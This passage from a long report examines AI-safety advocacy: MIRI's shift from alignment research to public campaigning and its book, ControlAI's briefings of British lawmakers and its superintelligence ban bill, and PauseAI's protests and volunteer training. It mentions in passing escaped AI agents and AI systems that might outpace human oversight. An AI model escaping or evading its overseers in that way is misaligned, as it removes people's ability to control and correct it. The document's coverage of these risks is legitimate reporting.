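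MIRI's own summaries are imprecise about the dates too. In its fundraising appeal at the end of 2025, MIRI (2025) described technical research as its main focus from 2000 to about 2022. Bourgon's more detailed history implies a shorter period, since MIRI spent most of 2006 to 2012 building communities and most of 2021 and 2022 looking for a plan.

### Less hope in research, more hope in the public

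Bourgon said MIRI made the shift because it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and more hope that it could persuade the public and policymakers. He admitted that an international agreement faced obvious obstacles, and that until recently MIRI had put much more hope in alignment despite seeing little progress there.

He listed three developments in 2023 that changed MIRI's mind:

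1. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of MIRI's staff had expected. They already thought dangerous AI might be only a few years away, and some now found it more plausible that a company could build it with few new ideas or none.
2. Policymakers and the public responded better than expected to talk of extinction. Yudkowsky's February interview on the podcast Bankless went over well, and so did his article in TIME, which was the magazine's most-visited page for a week. Harlan Stewart, who wrote MIRI's newsletter, adds that the article led to worried questions at a White House press briefing.
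3. Famous scientists and the heads of leading AI companies began to speak about extinction in public. Bourgon saw the effect for himself at the Senate forum, where Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by asking the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI doomsday.

These are mostly signs that people are paying attention. A popular article and a polite hearing don't show that a government would give up frontier AI, and Bourgon wrote only that the situation looked a little less bleak than it had a year before.

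The order of events suggests that MIRI began campaigning more because it gained hope of persuading the public than because it lost hope in alignment research. Its leaders were already deeply pessimistic in 2021 and 2022, but they talked mainly to technical people then. They turned to the public after it had shown it would listen. The two reasons are hard to separate completely, because the AI products that alarmed the public also made MIRI expect dangerous AI sooner.

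### The "off switch" as a fallback

MIRI's second request, in case governments weren't ready for a halt, was the "off switch". In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, the institute's communications manager, Gretta Duleba (2024), addressed this "less dramatic" request to AI companies as well as governments.

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI so that society and alignment research could catch up. According to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), the statement got strong media coverage, and the institute asked its supporters to use the moment to press their political representatives for an international halt. This request went much further than Anthropic's statement, because a company can support having the option to pause without ever wanting to use it.

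### Lisa Thiergart's dissent

Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research program, argued in a footnote to the announcement that MIRI's advantage lay in research. She wanted it to hire more people to do experiments.

She also wanted MIRI to speak to different people. She thought the most serious gap was strong technical evidence for regulators, decision makers inside AI companies, and the scientists who advise governments, as opposed to philosophical arguments for the public. She expected more from changing minds inside the companies and building a consensus among researchers than from winning substantial regulation in the next one to three years. She also thought that for at least a year or two MIRI should help work out how regulators could base safety standards on sound measurements.

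Her three years run out in January 2027, and no international halt is in place. That fits her forecast, though it doesn't show that the research she preferred would have achieved more. MIRI followed part of her advice. In April 2024 it was setting up a technical governance team to research how governments could monitor and enforce rules for AI. Thiergart was one of the team's first two members, and the team's planned work included safety standards.

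### A blunt message

Duleba set out the public campaign in May 2024. MIRI's objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. She worried that ordinary lawmaking would turn any serious proposal into a weak compromise. She thought the only way around this was for politicians to understand that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children.

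MIRI planned to speak as plainly as it could. Duleba wrote that it wanted to "shatter" the Overton window, the range of ideas people consider acceptable to discuss, rather than shift it. Its main audience was policymakers and their staff, followed by the advisers they trust, especially those with a background in national security. It also needed to reach the general public, because elected politicians want to please voters. Most of the material would be introductory. MIRI still wanted to reach deeply technical people, who were its most committed supporters, but it neither expected nor needed to convince a large majority of recognized AI experts. Thiergart, by contrast, had hoped for something close to a scientific consensus.

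A commenter on the January announcement had already pointed out a risk in relying so heavily on the claim that alignment is hard. If the next few years brought alignment progress, or something most people couldn't distinguish from it, MIRI might lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings. Another commenter replied that MIRI should say what it believes, and that people should trust it less if it turns out to be wrong. Someone answering for MIRI agreed and added that MIRI didn't rely on this claim alone.

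In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had reduced ten known alignment faults, which might count as progress. The results don't reassure MIRI, but its reasons take some patience to follow, and a campaign aimed at the general public can't expect much patience.

### What became of the alignment researchers

In January 2024 Bourgon still promised to continue MIRI's alignment research and to expand the research team. *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter*, also by Stewart, announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky no longer expected this kind of work to produce significant results in time, because AI was advancing so fast.

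MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a new focus or turning it into an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella, with its own restricted funding, but decided that parting made the most sense. One newsletter reader asked for a post-mortem on Agent Foundations, and another asked for one on the 2013 decision to move into technical research.

At the end of 2025, MIRI said it still supported "a small amount" of alignment research in-house, without saying what the work was. Research remains a large category in its budget, but most of it is now on governance.

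### The Technical Governance Team

The new team started with Thiergart and Peter Barnett, and planned to grow to five to eight people by the end of 2024. Its first jobs included looking for weaknesses in responsible scaling policies, the rules AI companies write for themselves, and answering official requests for comment. By June it had sent comments to NIST, the American standards agency, and responded to a proposal on AI risk from four US senators.

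*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the team's May 2025 research agenda, compares several ways the world might handle advanced AI, including light regulation much like today's and a world where countries use sabotage and deterrence to slow AI development. It concludes that every path except building an off switch and halting carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. The team worked inside an organization that already wanted a halt, so this conclusion is unsurprising and should carry less weight than the analysis behind it.

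The team then moved on to details, including a draft international agreement (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). Team members joined working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI, where they tried to make the rules cover misalignment. Aaron Scher spoke to the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers about how to verify an agreement. The team also planned a 2026 research fellowship for groups of five to twenty people.

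This work still needs technical skill. To say how an inspector would detect the training of a large model, someone has to know how a company trains one and how many chips it uses. A researcher who gives up on alignment can therefore move into governance and keep doing research. Garrabrant's team, which specialized in the mathematics of ideal reasoning, had less to offer here, although Thiergart had hoped to use the team's experience to build theories that would help regulators.

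### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The campaign's largest project so far is the book that Yudkowsky and Soares published on September 16, 2025. According to Scott Alexander's review on Astral Codex Ten, the first part explains why AI is dangerous, the second tells a story of how a disaster might happen, and the third discusses what to do. Alexander thought MIRI was betting that the public was tired of cautious, carefully tested messages and might respond to a clear one.

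According to MIRI, the book "made a pretty significant splash". MIRI (2025) reported on social media that it reached seventh place on the New York Times combined print and e-book nonfiction list and eighth on the hardcover list. Yoshua Bengio, the economist Ben Bernanke, a retired three-star general, Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon all praised it. Interviews with Yudkowsky and Soares reached millions of people. MIRI also said that members of Congress had told it the book influenced their thinking.

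MIRI acknowledged that reviewers were often polarized. In The New York Times, Stephen Marche compared the book to a Scientology manual. In The Guardian, David Shariatmadari found the book clear but its conclusions hard to accept, and thought that anyone who cares about the future has a responsibility to read it.

Some of the less favorable reviewers knew the subject well. In *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier found the book more accessible and up to date than Yudkowsky and Soares's earlier writing, but "significantly less coherent", with puzzling examples and premises they never fully explain. Kraus, reviewing it for the legal and national security site Lawfare, thought the argument depended on three unsettled questions. These criticisms matter more for MIRI's strategy than Marche's insult, because Duleba wanted to reach advisers who think carefully about risk, and such readers notice missing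 steps. Introductory books have to leave things out, though, and MIRI published a long online supplement for people who wanted more.

Sales and interviews show that the book reached people, but evidence that it changed policy is much harder to find. MIRI's report of what members of Congress said in private is hard to check. MIRI itself thought it was too early to judge the book's effect, and did not yet know how far better conversations would lead to action. One visible sign came in January 2026, when Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress, as Yudkowsky and colleagues later recalled.

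### MIRI in 2026

At the end of 2025, MIRI's communications team had about seven full-time employees, including Soares and Yudkowsky. The team expected to produce less new material and to spend more time helping others use its existing material and responding to news. One staff member warned donors in the fundraiser's comments that the past was a poor guide to these plans, because MIRI intended to try things unlike anything it had done before, and could offer only the book as a comparison.

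By the end of June 2026 MIRI had launched AI StopWatch, a channel that publishes daily commentary. It covers jobs, robots, privacy and low-quality AI content as well as extinction, because MIRI hopes that readers drawn by those subjects will also listen to its warnings about superintelligence. This approach is gentler than Duleba's plan to shatter the Overton window, though MIRI still says what it believes. MIRI's governance team had six papers accepted for a workshop at a major research conference, the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. MIRI also invited its readers to a march in San Francisco on July 11 under the slogan "Stop the AI Race".

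The biggest surge of public attention since 2023 began on September 8, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Within days his post had more than 150 million views, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (2026). Yudkowsky named the day after Coxon. The newspaper's columnist wrote that Yudkowsky had tried for years, "with little luck", to make people see the urgency.

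That seems unfair to MIRI, whose book was a bestseller, but it suggests that a resignation can do what years of argument can't. It also partly supports Thiergart's view that people inside the companies were the ones to win over. But Coxon got his effect by speaking plainly to the public about extinction, much as Duleba had recommended. Nobody can say how much MIRI's work prepared his audience. The Hugging Face breach, which became public in July, probably contributed a good deal.

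MIRI used this opportunity and gave away 1,000 e-books a week later, on the book's first anniversary. Soares asked in an essay, *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, why companies that are so worried don't simply stop. In Exame he compared their safety teams to alchemists who improve their laboratory's ventilation, which is useful but doesn't make the potion of immortality work. Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*, from October, reports that he wants companies to stop training general-purpose AI and work instead on narrower systems, for cancer research or safer self-driving cars. By then he put the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years at more than 50%.

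MIRI was still adding staff in November, when thezvi noted in *AI #193* that Zac Hill had joined. In its more recent publications, MIRI increasingly addresses governments. Scher wrote a post about the danger of superintelligence and the policy world, and Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed it on the institute's behalf. In October MIRI updated a memo that collects statements by the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures in favor of international cooperation on AI. The memo responds to the objection that a halt is pointless because China would never join. The statements show that Chinese leaders have been willing to talk since at least 2017, but not whether they would let foreign inspectors into a data center.

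## How ControlAI brings its case to lawmakers

Like MIRI, ControlAI wants governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, but it puts much of its effort into meeting politicians one at a time. Since late 2024 its staff have written to British lawmakers, briefed those who agreed to a meeting and asked them to sign a public statement. In September 2026 the Labour member of parliament (MP) Alex Sobel, one of the signatories, introduced a bill that ControlAI had written.

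### Ties to an alignment company

Before founding ControlAI, Andrea Miotti worked on policy and governance at Conjecture, a London company that Connor Leahy and others started in 2022 to do alignment research. In November 2025, when Leahy was still Conjecture's chief executive, ControlAI publicized his view that the coalition calling for a ban on superintelligence makes the danger harder to ignore. Leahy and Miotti also testified in the same series of Canadian parliamentary hearings.

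ControlAI is only a partial example of the turn from alignment research to campaigning. Miotti came from an alignment company, but his field was policy. Leahy fits better because he ran a company that did alignment research and came to support a ban.

ControlAI's early campaigns each focused on a particular decision or harm. After the Bletchley summit, it opposed an attempt by France, Germany and Italy to exempt the largest general-purpose models from binding rules in the European Union's AI Act. In 2024 it campaigned for laws against deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos of real people. Deepfakes have little to do with misalignment, because the people who make them usually get what they intended. At the end of that year, the group began its campaign on extinction risk.

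### The Direct Institutional Plan

ControlAI calls its method the Direct Institutional Plan. Staff write policies that would prevent superintelligence, then explain the danger to everyone with a part in the democratic process, including lawmakers, officials and journalists, and ask each of them to take a public position. Andrea Miotti (2026) argues that countries won't accept the sacrifices needed to stop superintelligence until their leaders believe in the threat. He wants enough countries to take the threat as seriously as nuclear war, so that together they could use inspections and sanctions against anyone who tried to build superintelligence. He calls Britain the proof of concept.

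ControlAI had no connections in Parliament, so it began by writing to every lawmaker in the country. About three of its staff handle the British meetings. Miotti says they talk about human extinction "without mincing words", and that many of the politicians they meet have never heard of the risk and leave as supporters.

Staff then ask the politician to sign a short statement, and ControlAI adds the name to a public list. Its *Campaign Statement* lists 120 people, including a former minister for AI, two bishops and John McDonnell, a veteran of the Labour left. The list lets cautious politicians see that colleagues from their own party have already signed. ControlAI told a reader of Miotti's article that much of its approach is making sure people know that other people know about the risk.

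Signing the statement commits lawmakers to no further work, so the next steps need a smaller number of enthusiasts. ControlAI wrote a complete bill with help from parliamentary lawyers, presented it to the prime minister's office, and invited lawmakers on its website to introduce it. The actor Stephen Fry endorsed the idea. Sobel went through nearly the whole process. He signed the statement, wrote the article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* in December 2025, proposed an amendment the following March, and introduced the bill in September.

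ControlAI also gives members of the public an easy way to write to their representatives. By its own count, more than 30,000 people in Britain and the United States had sent over 160,000 messages by January 2026. These messages seem to persuade far fewer politicians than meetings do. Two members of Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that works with ControlAI, estimate that over 10,000 emails from British subscribers produced between five and ten signatures.

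### What a signature means

The statement's signatories note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads want the world to give priority to the risk of extinction from AI. They praise specialized AI, such as systems for medicine, but warn that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. They say Britain can gain the benefits and limit the risks by keeping its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful systems.

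That promise comes from the Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto, so a Labour MP can sign without asking for anything new. More importantly, binding regulation is much weaker than a ban. A law requiring companies to test their models and report accidents would fulfil the promise while still letting them try to build superintelligence.

ControlAI's supporters want quite different things. Lord Fairfax told the House of Lords in January 2026 that Britain should prevent superintelligence on its own soil and seek an international agreement to prohibit it, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), a site that republishes the official record. Baroness Berger, who leads the campaign in the Lords, described a more modest aim to Fortune's Kamal Ahmed (2026) in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* For her, success means guardrails, formal recognition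 of superintelligence as a security threat, and serious investment in Britain's own AI industry. Her support for investment suggests that she does not want a halt to all frontier AI.

The total is therefore best read as the number of lawmakers who will publicly link AI to extinction and ask for some kind of law, not all of whom would necessarily vote for a ban. It is still remarkable, because when the campaign began, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement about AI and extinction.

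### How many lawmakers signed

Two Torchbearer members, one of whom writes as lgonza, studied the campaign in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum. They report that it had 125 signatories by May 5, 2026, after about sixteen months and more than 160 meetings. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the House of Commons and the House of Lords, and 32 in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

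ControlAI has 125 signatures and has held 160 meetings, or nearly 0.8 signatures per meeting. That ratio overstates the effect of a meeting, because some politicians signed by email or had made up their minds beforehand. Among those who didn't already support the campaign, about 48.5% signed after a briefing. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so perhaps a third of the 125 came in some other way.

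Nearly half of ControlAI's meetings with lawmakers succeeded, which is a high rate for such a strange subject. However, Britain has roughly 1,700 national and devolved lawmakers, and if ControlAI wrote to all of them, only about one in ten agreed to meet. Lawmakers who agree to a half-hour meeting about extinction are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore the email, so the next 160 meetings might go worse.

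Westminster has 650 MPs and around 800 peers, so the 93 signatories there make up between 6% and 7% of its members. lgonza and the co-author give a higher figure, 8.9% of "all parliamentarians", but they seem to have divided all 125 signatories, including devolved lawmakers who don't vote on Westminster bills, by Westminster's membership alone. Scotland and Wales held elections two days after the count, and 25 of the 32 devolved signatories on ControlAI's list sat in those two parliaments, so some have probably left office.

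Growth may have slowed as well. The total passed 85 in early November 2025, 110 by the following March and 125 in May. At the end of July, Ahmed still put it at more than 125, even though the Hugging Face breach had just become news. By then ControlAI may have been putting more effort into its bill than into collecting names.

#### Comparison with other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and conclude that it recruited lawmakers about as fast as the best of them, with fewer staff and fewer advantages. Three of the eight asked individual members of Parliament to support a definite cause and are fairly easy to compare. The yearly rates below are the number of supporters divided by the length of the campaign.

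| Campaign | Supporters at Westminster | Period | Per year | What supporters did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 93 MPs and peers | 16 months | 70 | Signed the statement |
| Zero Hour | 192 MPs and 54 peers | 5.5 years | 45 | Backed a climate and nature bill |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 | Backed a referendum on EU membership |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | Signed a parliamentary motion for a climate law |

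ControlAI's campaign looks less exceptional if only MPs are counted. About 46 MPs signed in sixteen months, or 35 a year, the same rate as Zero Hour. The People's Pledge recruited MPs more than twice as fast. ControlAI's lead over Zero Hour comes from peers, who don't face voters, and its full total of 125 also includes devolved lawmakers. New campaigns may also grow faster than old ones because they start with the people who are easiest to persuade.

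ControlAI had a much harder subject than the other groups. Parliament had already set a net-zero target for carbon emissions when Zero Hour began. The People's Pledge had a sympathetic press, and polls showed 61% support for a referendum before it started. lgonza and the co-author also chose well-known and fairly successful campaigns, so an average performance among them would still be good.

They disclose their conflict of interest. Some of ControlAI's staff founded Torchbearer Community, and ControlAI commented on the draft and supplied much of the data. They recommend that donors give ControlAI more money, but their evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that direct briefings are a quick way to collect names on an unfamiliar subject.

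Eighteen months after Friends of the Earth started the Big Ask, the government put a climate bill in its program, and Parliament passed it in 2008. Roughly ten to twenty of the charity's staff worked on Parliament, and around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs. The campaign doesn't show that collecting names leads to laws.

### Sobel's amendment and bill

ControlAI counts two debates in the House of Lords among its results. In a speech on January 29, 2026, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Lord Hunt named ControlAI as part of a growing coalition and urged the government to take the lead. He said that Demis Hassabis had told an audience in Davos the week before that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in.

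ControlAI helped draft an amendment to the government's cybersecurity bill. Sobel and a cross-party group proposed it on March 18, with 11 MPs as co-sponsors. The amendment would have let a minister order data centers or AI systems to shut down in an emergency, for example if an AI threatened large-scale harm to human life. This "kill switch" resembles the off switch that MIRI wants as a fallback, though it would cover only Britain. The government has since rejected the idea, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq.

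The September bill contained the ban that the campaign statement left out. According to its title page, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would prohibit developing, deploying and operating superintelligent systems. ControlAI published the text on September 7 (MLex, *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group*, 2026), and Sobel introduced it the next day under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP outside the government make a short speech for a new law. Sobel said the country might not get many more early warnings like the summer's escaped agents, and he wanted Britain to use its coming presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to start international talks (Sobel).

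On September 11 more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and pursue an international agreement through the G20. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that they included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The letter, signed by about 5% of Westminster, measures support for a ban better than the campaign statement does. Several signatories, such as Butler and McDonnell, had already signed the statement, so some people do move from its weaker demand to the letter's stronger one. But even if everyone who signed the letter had also signed the statement, about 20 of the statement's 93 Westminster signatories would not have signed the letter.

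The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, for Friday, November 13. Bills from individual MPs rarely survive this stage without the government's help. MPs debate them in order until time runs out, and then any member can block each remaining bill by calling out "Object". Parallel Parliament (2025) shows four bills in a row blocked this way on July 11, 2025. One was Zero Hour's climate bill, which has about four times as many supporters in the Commons as ControlAI's statement. The objection delayed it by more than ten months.

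The press reported little or nothing about what happened to Sobel's bill on November 13, so the Commons probably either didn't reach it or postponed it in the same way. The bill could come back, since the current session of Parliament will probably last until at least late 2027, but a new date would make little difference without government support.

### The government's answer

On the day Sobel introduced the bill, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers would not support it but were exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. A week later, Stan reported the government's view that a ban was not the right approach.

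Ministers had taken a similar position for months. In December 2025 the technology minister Kanishka Narayan wrote that people should take the possibility of superintelligence seriously, and pointed to the AI Security Institute's work gathering evidence about the risks (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In July 2026 a minister told the Lords that the government was preparing a "regulation for growth" bill so that rules would help the country benefit from AI (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Labour had still not fulfilled the manifesto promise on which ControlAI had based its statement.

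ControlAI mostly talks to people who can't decide the matter. In official records from late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 meetings on AI between ministers and the AI industry or its allies, and about one with ControlAI. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. Ministers have good reasons to meet companies, and many lobbying contacts never appear in these records. But the British government controls most of the time for making laws, so the support of a hundred backbenchers may matter less than that of a few ministers.

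By November 30 Burnham sounded much more alarmed. He told a committee of senior MPs that day that the world was at a tipping point, because AI systems might soon improve themselves with little or no human involvement. According to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), he cited advice from the AI Security Institute that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. He wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at a summit in November 2027, and he will chair a new cabinet committee on the subject.

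10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails for the compact:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can trust that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

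None of the four is a ban, and companies could try to meet all of them while still building more capable models. The first is close to a definition of alignment.

Sobel and the letter's signatories had asked for international talks through the G20, and they will get them on milder terms. ControlAI may deserve some credit, since it had briefed the prime minister's office and helped make superintelligence a normal subject in Parliament. But Burnham had other reasons to act. He had just spoken to Dario Amodei and Hassabis, and attackers using AI tools had disrupted the government department that pays benefits. Lawmakers who don't appear on ControlAI's list were worried too, including the Labour MP Darren Jones, who had publicly urged the United Nations to intervene.

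### Canada, Germany and the United States

ControlAI is now trying the same method abroad with very small teams. In Canada, a single employee met about 100 lawmakers in nine months. Parliament then held several hearings on superintelligence, where Miotti and a colleague testified, as did MIRI's Malo Bourgon and two leaders of the Future of Life Institute. One speaker said that the rest of the world eventually recovers from a nuclear meltdown, but warned that people might not get a second chance with smarter-than-human AI (House of Commons of Canada (2026)). ControlAI's Canadian campaign openly calls for prohibition, so its supporter count will be easier to interpret than the British one.

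The work in Germany is at an earlier stage and also has one employee. Between January and March 2026, the number of lawmakers ControlAI had briefed in Canada and Germany combined rose from about 50 to more than 100. So far this mostly shows that lawmakers in other countries will also agree to a meeting, though Miotti takes it as proof that the method works there.

In about nine months, ControlAI's US staff, equivalent to a little over one full-time employee, met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices. That is roughly one in six of the 535 voting members' offices, usually reached through staff. ControlAI plans to expand most in the United States, which makes sense because the leading AI companies are American and a British ban wouldn't stop them.

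The closest American counterpart to Sobel's bill is the one from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar. ControlAI wrote and published the British draft, but how much it contributed to the American bill is unclear. Both bills combine a ban on superintelligence with limits on systems that could help create it, but people with the same fear could easily have arrived at that design separately. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that employees of leading AI companies endorsed the American bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI.

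Support for the American bill looks narrower than ControlAI's British coalition, which includes Conservatives, Liberal Democrats and Scottish nationalists as well as Labour. Sanders and Casar, both leading progressives, introduced the bill in a Republican-controlled Congress, where it is unlikely to pass. According to The Standard, the House and Senate versions went to separate committees. An emergency shutdown power like Sobel's seems to have broader appeal. In July, Ahmed reported that members of both American parties had introduced an AI Kill Switch Act.

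## How PauseAI uses protest and volunteers

ControlAI's staff meet lawmakers one at a time. PauseAI wants lawmakers to hear about AI from their own voters as well, so it recruits and trains volunteers, who march and write to politicians. It has never been a research organization. Its founder, Joep Meindertsma, was a database engineer who ran a software company and had spent several years reading about AI safety, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking.

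### From a chat server to a federation

Meindertsma began with a server on the chat service Discord, where the first members met for weekly calls. Some then started groups in their own countries, usually with no organizing experience. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes admit that luck mattered a good deal at this stage, because a group could collapse when one or two volunteers got busy or moved away.

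A small paid team has run PauseAI since December 2025, when it replaced a leadership group of about twenty. Meindertsma chairs the board, and Maxime Fournes, who built up the French chapter, is chief executive. Under the charter that PauseAI (2026) adopted in March, a few people in one city can form a local group, and a group able to run long campaigns can become a chapter. Chapters choose most of their own activities but must keep to a common message and code of conduct. If a chapter doesn't, the international team can take away its right to use the name. By mid-2026 PauseAI had more than fifteen national groups, and about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer.

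PauseAI US is a separate legal entity from PauseAI, as its director Holly Elmore notes in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*. Around the start of September 2026, PauseAI's chief executive emailed supporters that PauseAI no longer endorsed the American group's leadership. The email includes the lines "We do not make humans the problem. The problem is their actions." Elmore has said that it is wrong to work for AI companies or to defend them, and has called for a "Nuremberg Trial" of their employees. The LessWrong post *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* set off a long argument about the email.

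Yudkowsky commented that in PauseAI's place he would be frantic to cut ties. Other readers thought the reasoning was bad even if the decision was right, since people need to judge character to know whom to trust. The rule is also hard to keep. Critics have complained about PauseAI protesters chanting "Demis Hassabis, reckless!", though a defender in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI* called the chant tame. But one British reader said they had hesitated to join PauseAI UK because the shared name led them to assume that PauseAI approved of Elmore's hostility.

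### A simpler demand

PauseAI's charter calls for a pause on the most powerful AI systems "until binding international safety standards are in place". This seems weaker than the condition in its earlier proposals, which would have kept the pause until people knew how to build such systems safely. Governments could agree on standards before anyone solves alignment. Da Rui and Fournes keep the older condition, writing that humanity should not build superintelligence without knowing how to keep it safe. PauseAI would have to choose between the two conditions if a treaty were ever close.

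PauseAI has also stopped asking individual countries to act at once. Da Rui and Fournes say that it wants a binding international treaty and never a unilateral pause. They call the pause a tool and would back a better one if it came along. They chose it because they think a movement needs one clear demand and can't rally behind a list of carefully hedged policies.

### Why a lawmaker might need to hear from voters

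da Rui and Fournes ask readers to imagine that someone from ControlAI briefs a member of the European Parliament. She believes most of what she hears and then does nothing, because acting would mean a fight with an industry her government is courting, and none of her voters has ever mentioned the subject. They say they met a real example in February 2026, when Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with PauseAI at its conference in Brussels but asked for more public support.

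ControlAI's results in Britain suggest that the example exaggerates slightly, since many lawmakers signed its statement after a briefing, though signing committed them to little. A reader also objected that the Trump administration had restricted one of Anthropic's models without any mass movement asking for it. Fournes conceded that governments sometimes act without public pressure, but replied that one president can quickly undo another's decision, whereas a lasting international pause would need voters' support.

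PauseAI's main tool for emailing politicians is Activoice, a website where supporters can send their representatives a personalized email in under a minute. Each chapter supplies its own list of politicians. Before a summit on AI in India in February 2026, twelve chapters sent thousands of emails in fourteen countries in their first joint campaign. Da Rui and Fournes base their case for the emails on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who wrote that politicians notice a movement when its members seem worthy, united, numerous and committed. They don't expect the emails to persuade anyone by argument.

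Politicians know that an email that takes a minute to send shows little commitment, even when many people send one. ControlAI's mass emails in Britain won very few signatures. Letters that people write themselves and visits to a local office are probably more effective, but they need volunteers who know what to say.

#### Training volunteers

PauseAI spends much of its effort training organizers who can train others, so that its growth doesn't depend on hiring. In Germany, for example, a volunteer who looks after local groups travels to a new city, plans the first event with people there and helps them advertise it. The new group then joins a monthly call, and the national chapter keeps the group going if its leader leaves.

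The largest training events are conferences called PauseCon. The first, in London in June 2025, drew about 60 volunteers, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. They learned about AI policy, handed out flyers and held a protest. About 80 people from 15 countries came to the one in Brussels the following February, and some of them then founded a Belgian chapter. PauseAI US held its own PauseCon in Washington in 2026, with a lobbying workshop, meetings with congressional offices and a protest at the Capitol. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* describes a participant who found the group's strategy more reasonable than expected.

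da Rui and Fournes cite research to support this approach. The sociologist Doug McAdam studied people who had applied to join Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. The applicants who went differed from those who dropped out mainly in having friends who were going and some experience of organizing. Strength of conviction mattered less. This is a reason to build local groups instead of relying on publicity, though writing to a politician takes much less courage than going to Mississippi in 1964.

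### The protests, 2023 to 2026

PauseAI lists its main protests up to mid-2025 without attendance figures. Holly Elmore organized other protests in the United States, including one in 2023 against Meta's decision to release its language models openly, according to The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*. The best independent attendance figures are for London, where the news site Transformer covered a march in February 2026 in *Scream if you want to move slower!*.

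| Date | Place | Press count | Organizers' count |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Microsoft's lobbying office, Brussels | – | A handful |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | – | – |
| February 2024 | OpenAI's headquarters, San Francisco | – | – |
| May 2024 | Thirteen countries, before the Seoul summit | – | – |
| February 2025 | Several countries, for the Paris summit | – | – |
| June 2025 | Google DeepMind, London | A few dozen | – |
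| February 2026 | London, past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind | About 300 at the peak | 300 (PauseAI); 500 over the whole day (Pull the Plug) |
| February 2026 | European Parliament, Brussels | – | – |
| November 2026 | London | "Hundreds" | – |

PauseAI called the February march in London the largest AI safety protest up to then. It organized the march with Pull the Plug, a new group whose founders include a co-founder of the climate movement Extinction Rebellion. Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI is developed, and much of the crowd had come out of concern for jobs, art or democracy. da Rui and Fournes report that people who came because of AI's present harms agreed on a pause by the end of the day. But a reporter from Transformer met a musician who instead wanted a licensing scheme for legitimate uses of AI.

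*One year of PauseAI UK* claims that attendance at its protests doubles about every seven months. From 300 in February, that rate would give roughly 700 by November. Yeni Şafak's report of "hundreds" fits either 700 or no growth. Attendance rose from a few dozen to 300 faster than the claimed rate, but a second group helped bring in the crowd.

The movement has also grown outside PauseAI. In July 2026 more than 200 people marched past AI company offices in San Francisco, led by Michaël Trazzi, who runs Stop the AI Race (Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*). On October 20 a coalition that included National Nurses United and the climate group Sunrise Movement held a nationwide walkout to "freeze AI", with a rally outside OpenAI's headquarters (KQED's *Freeze AI Now*, 2026). The organizer, Irreplaceable, lists Trazzi's group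 but not PauseAI among the partners on its page *National Walkout to Freeze AI*.

### Stop AI and the hunger strikes

Stop AI, a small group in the San Francisco area, shares PauseAI's fear of extinction but is willing to break the law. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices and gone to court for it. Its founders came from PauseAI, and Elmore told Fortune that she "kicked them out" over their plans for illegal civil disobedience (Goldman 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). So even the American group, which PauseAI later disowned for its harshness, had insisted on legal protest.

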